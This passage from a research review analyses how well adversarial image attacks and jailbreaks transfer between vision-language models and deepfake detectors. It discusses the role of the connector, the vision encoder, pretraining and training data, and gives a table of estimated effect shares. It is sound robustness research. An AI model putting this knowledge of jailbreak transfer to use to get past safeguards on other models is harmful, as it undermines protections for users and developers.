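In another test, they continued to train the attacked model on the same data. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score under attack was only about 40%, against about 30% without an attack. The two versions had the same training examples, architecture and starting weights, so sharing all three was not enough to preserve the weakness.

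Transfer also failed when two models started from the same parts but only one had its connector trained separately first. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the connector is critical. Gupta and colleagues agree, and found that models with the same vision and language parts can still represent a picture very differently just after the connector. By their account, a picture affects the language model much as an internal perturbation would. This fits the results, but Schaeffer and colleagues also note that an image can be altered in vastly more ways than a short text, so an attack can easily find an alteration that works only on the model it was developed on.

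Attacks with less demanding aims do transfer between vision-language models. For example, the single perturbation by Huang and colleagues lowered captioning scores on four of them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that adversarial images affect such models mainly through the vision encoder. If so, similar encoders may be enough to transfer an attack that only has to spoil a caption, while a jailbreak also needs the connector and the language model to respond in a particular way. Untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers differ similarly.

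Even the simpler attacks can transfer less well between different encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) compared two encoders and found that they emphasized different regions of the same picture. A perturbation designed for one encoder may therefore have little effect on the regions the other emphasizes.

### The share that belongs to training data

Only the deepfake study varied backbone, pretraining and training data independently, so it offers the best basis for an estimate. Adding up its three main effects and dividing each by the total gives these rough shares:

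| Source of the effect | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the final task | 9% | 35% |
| Pretraining | 27% | 40% |
| Backbone | 64% | 25% |

If pretraining counts as overlap in training data, the share for data is just over a third under AutoAttack and three quarters under the Carlini-Wagner attack. If only the final training set counts, the share is about a tenth under AutoAttack and about a third under Carlini-Wagner. Architecture was also the most important factor in the DUMB testbed of Alecci and colleagues, but it was not for the second attack on deepfake detectors.

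These shares assume that the effects add up, which Mamede and colleagues did not test. They also depend on which backbones and training data the experiment compared. Architecture's share would have been smaller with six similar backbones, and training data's share might have been larger if the models had been trained on separate sets of real faces.

Nobody has published a comparable grid for language models, so we can't divide the effect this way for them. The distillation results show that training data can increase the transfer of text jailbreaks. For image jailbreaks, training data probably accounts for only a small share of transfer, since transfer nearly disappeared between two versions of a model with identical training data.
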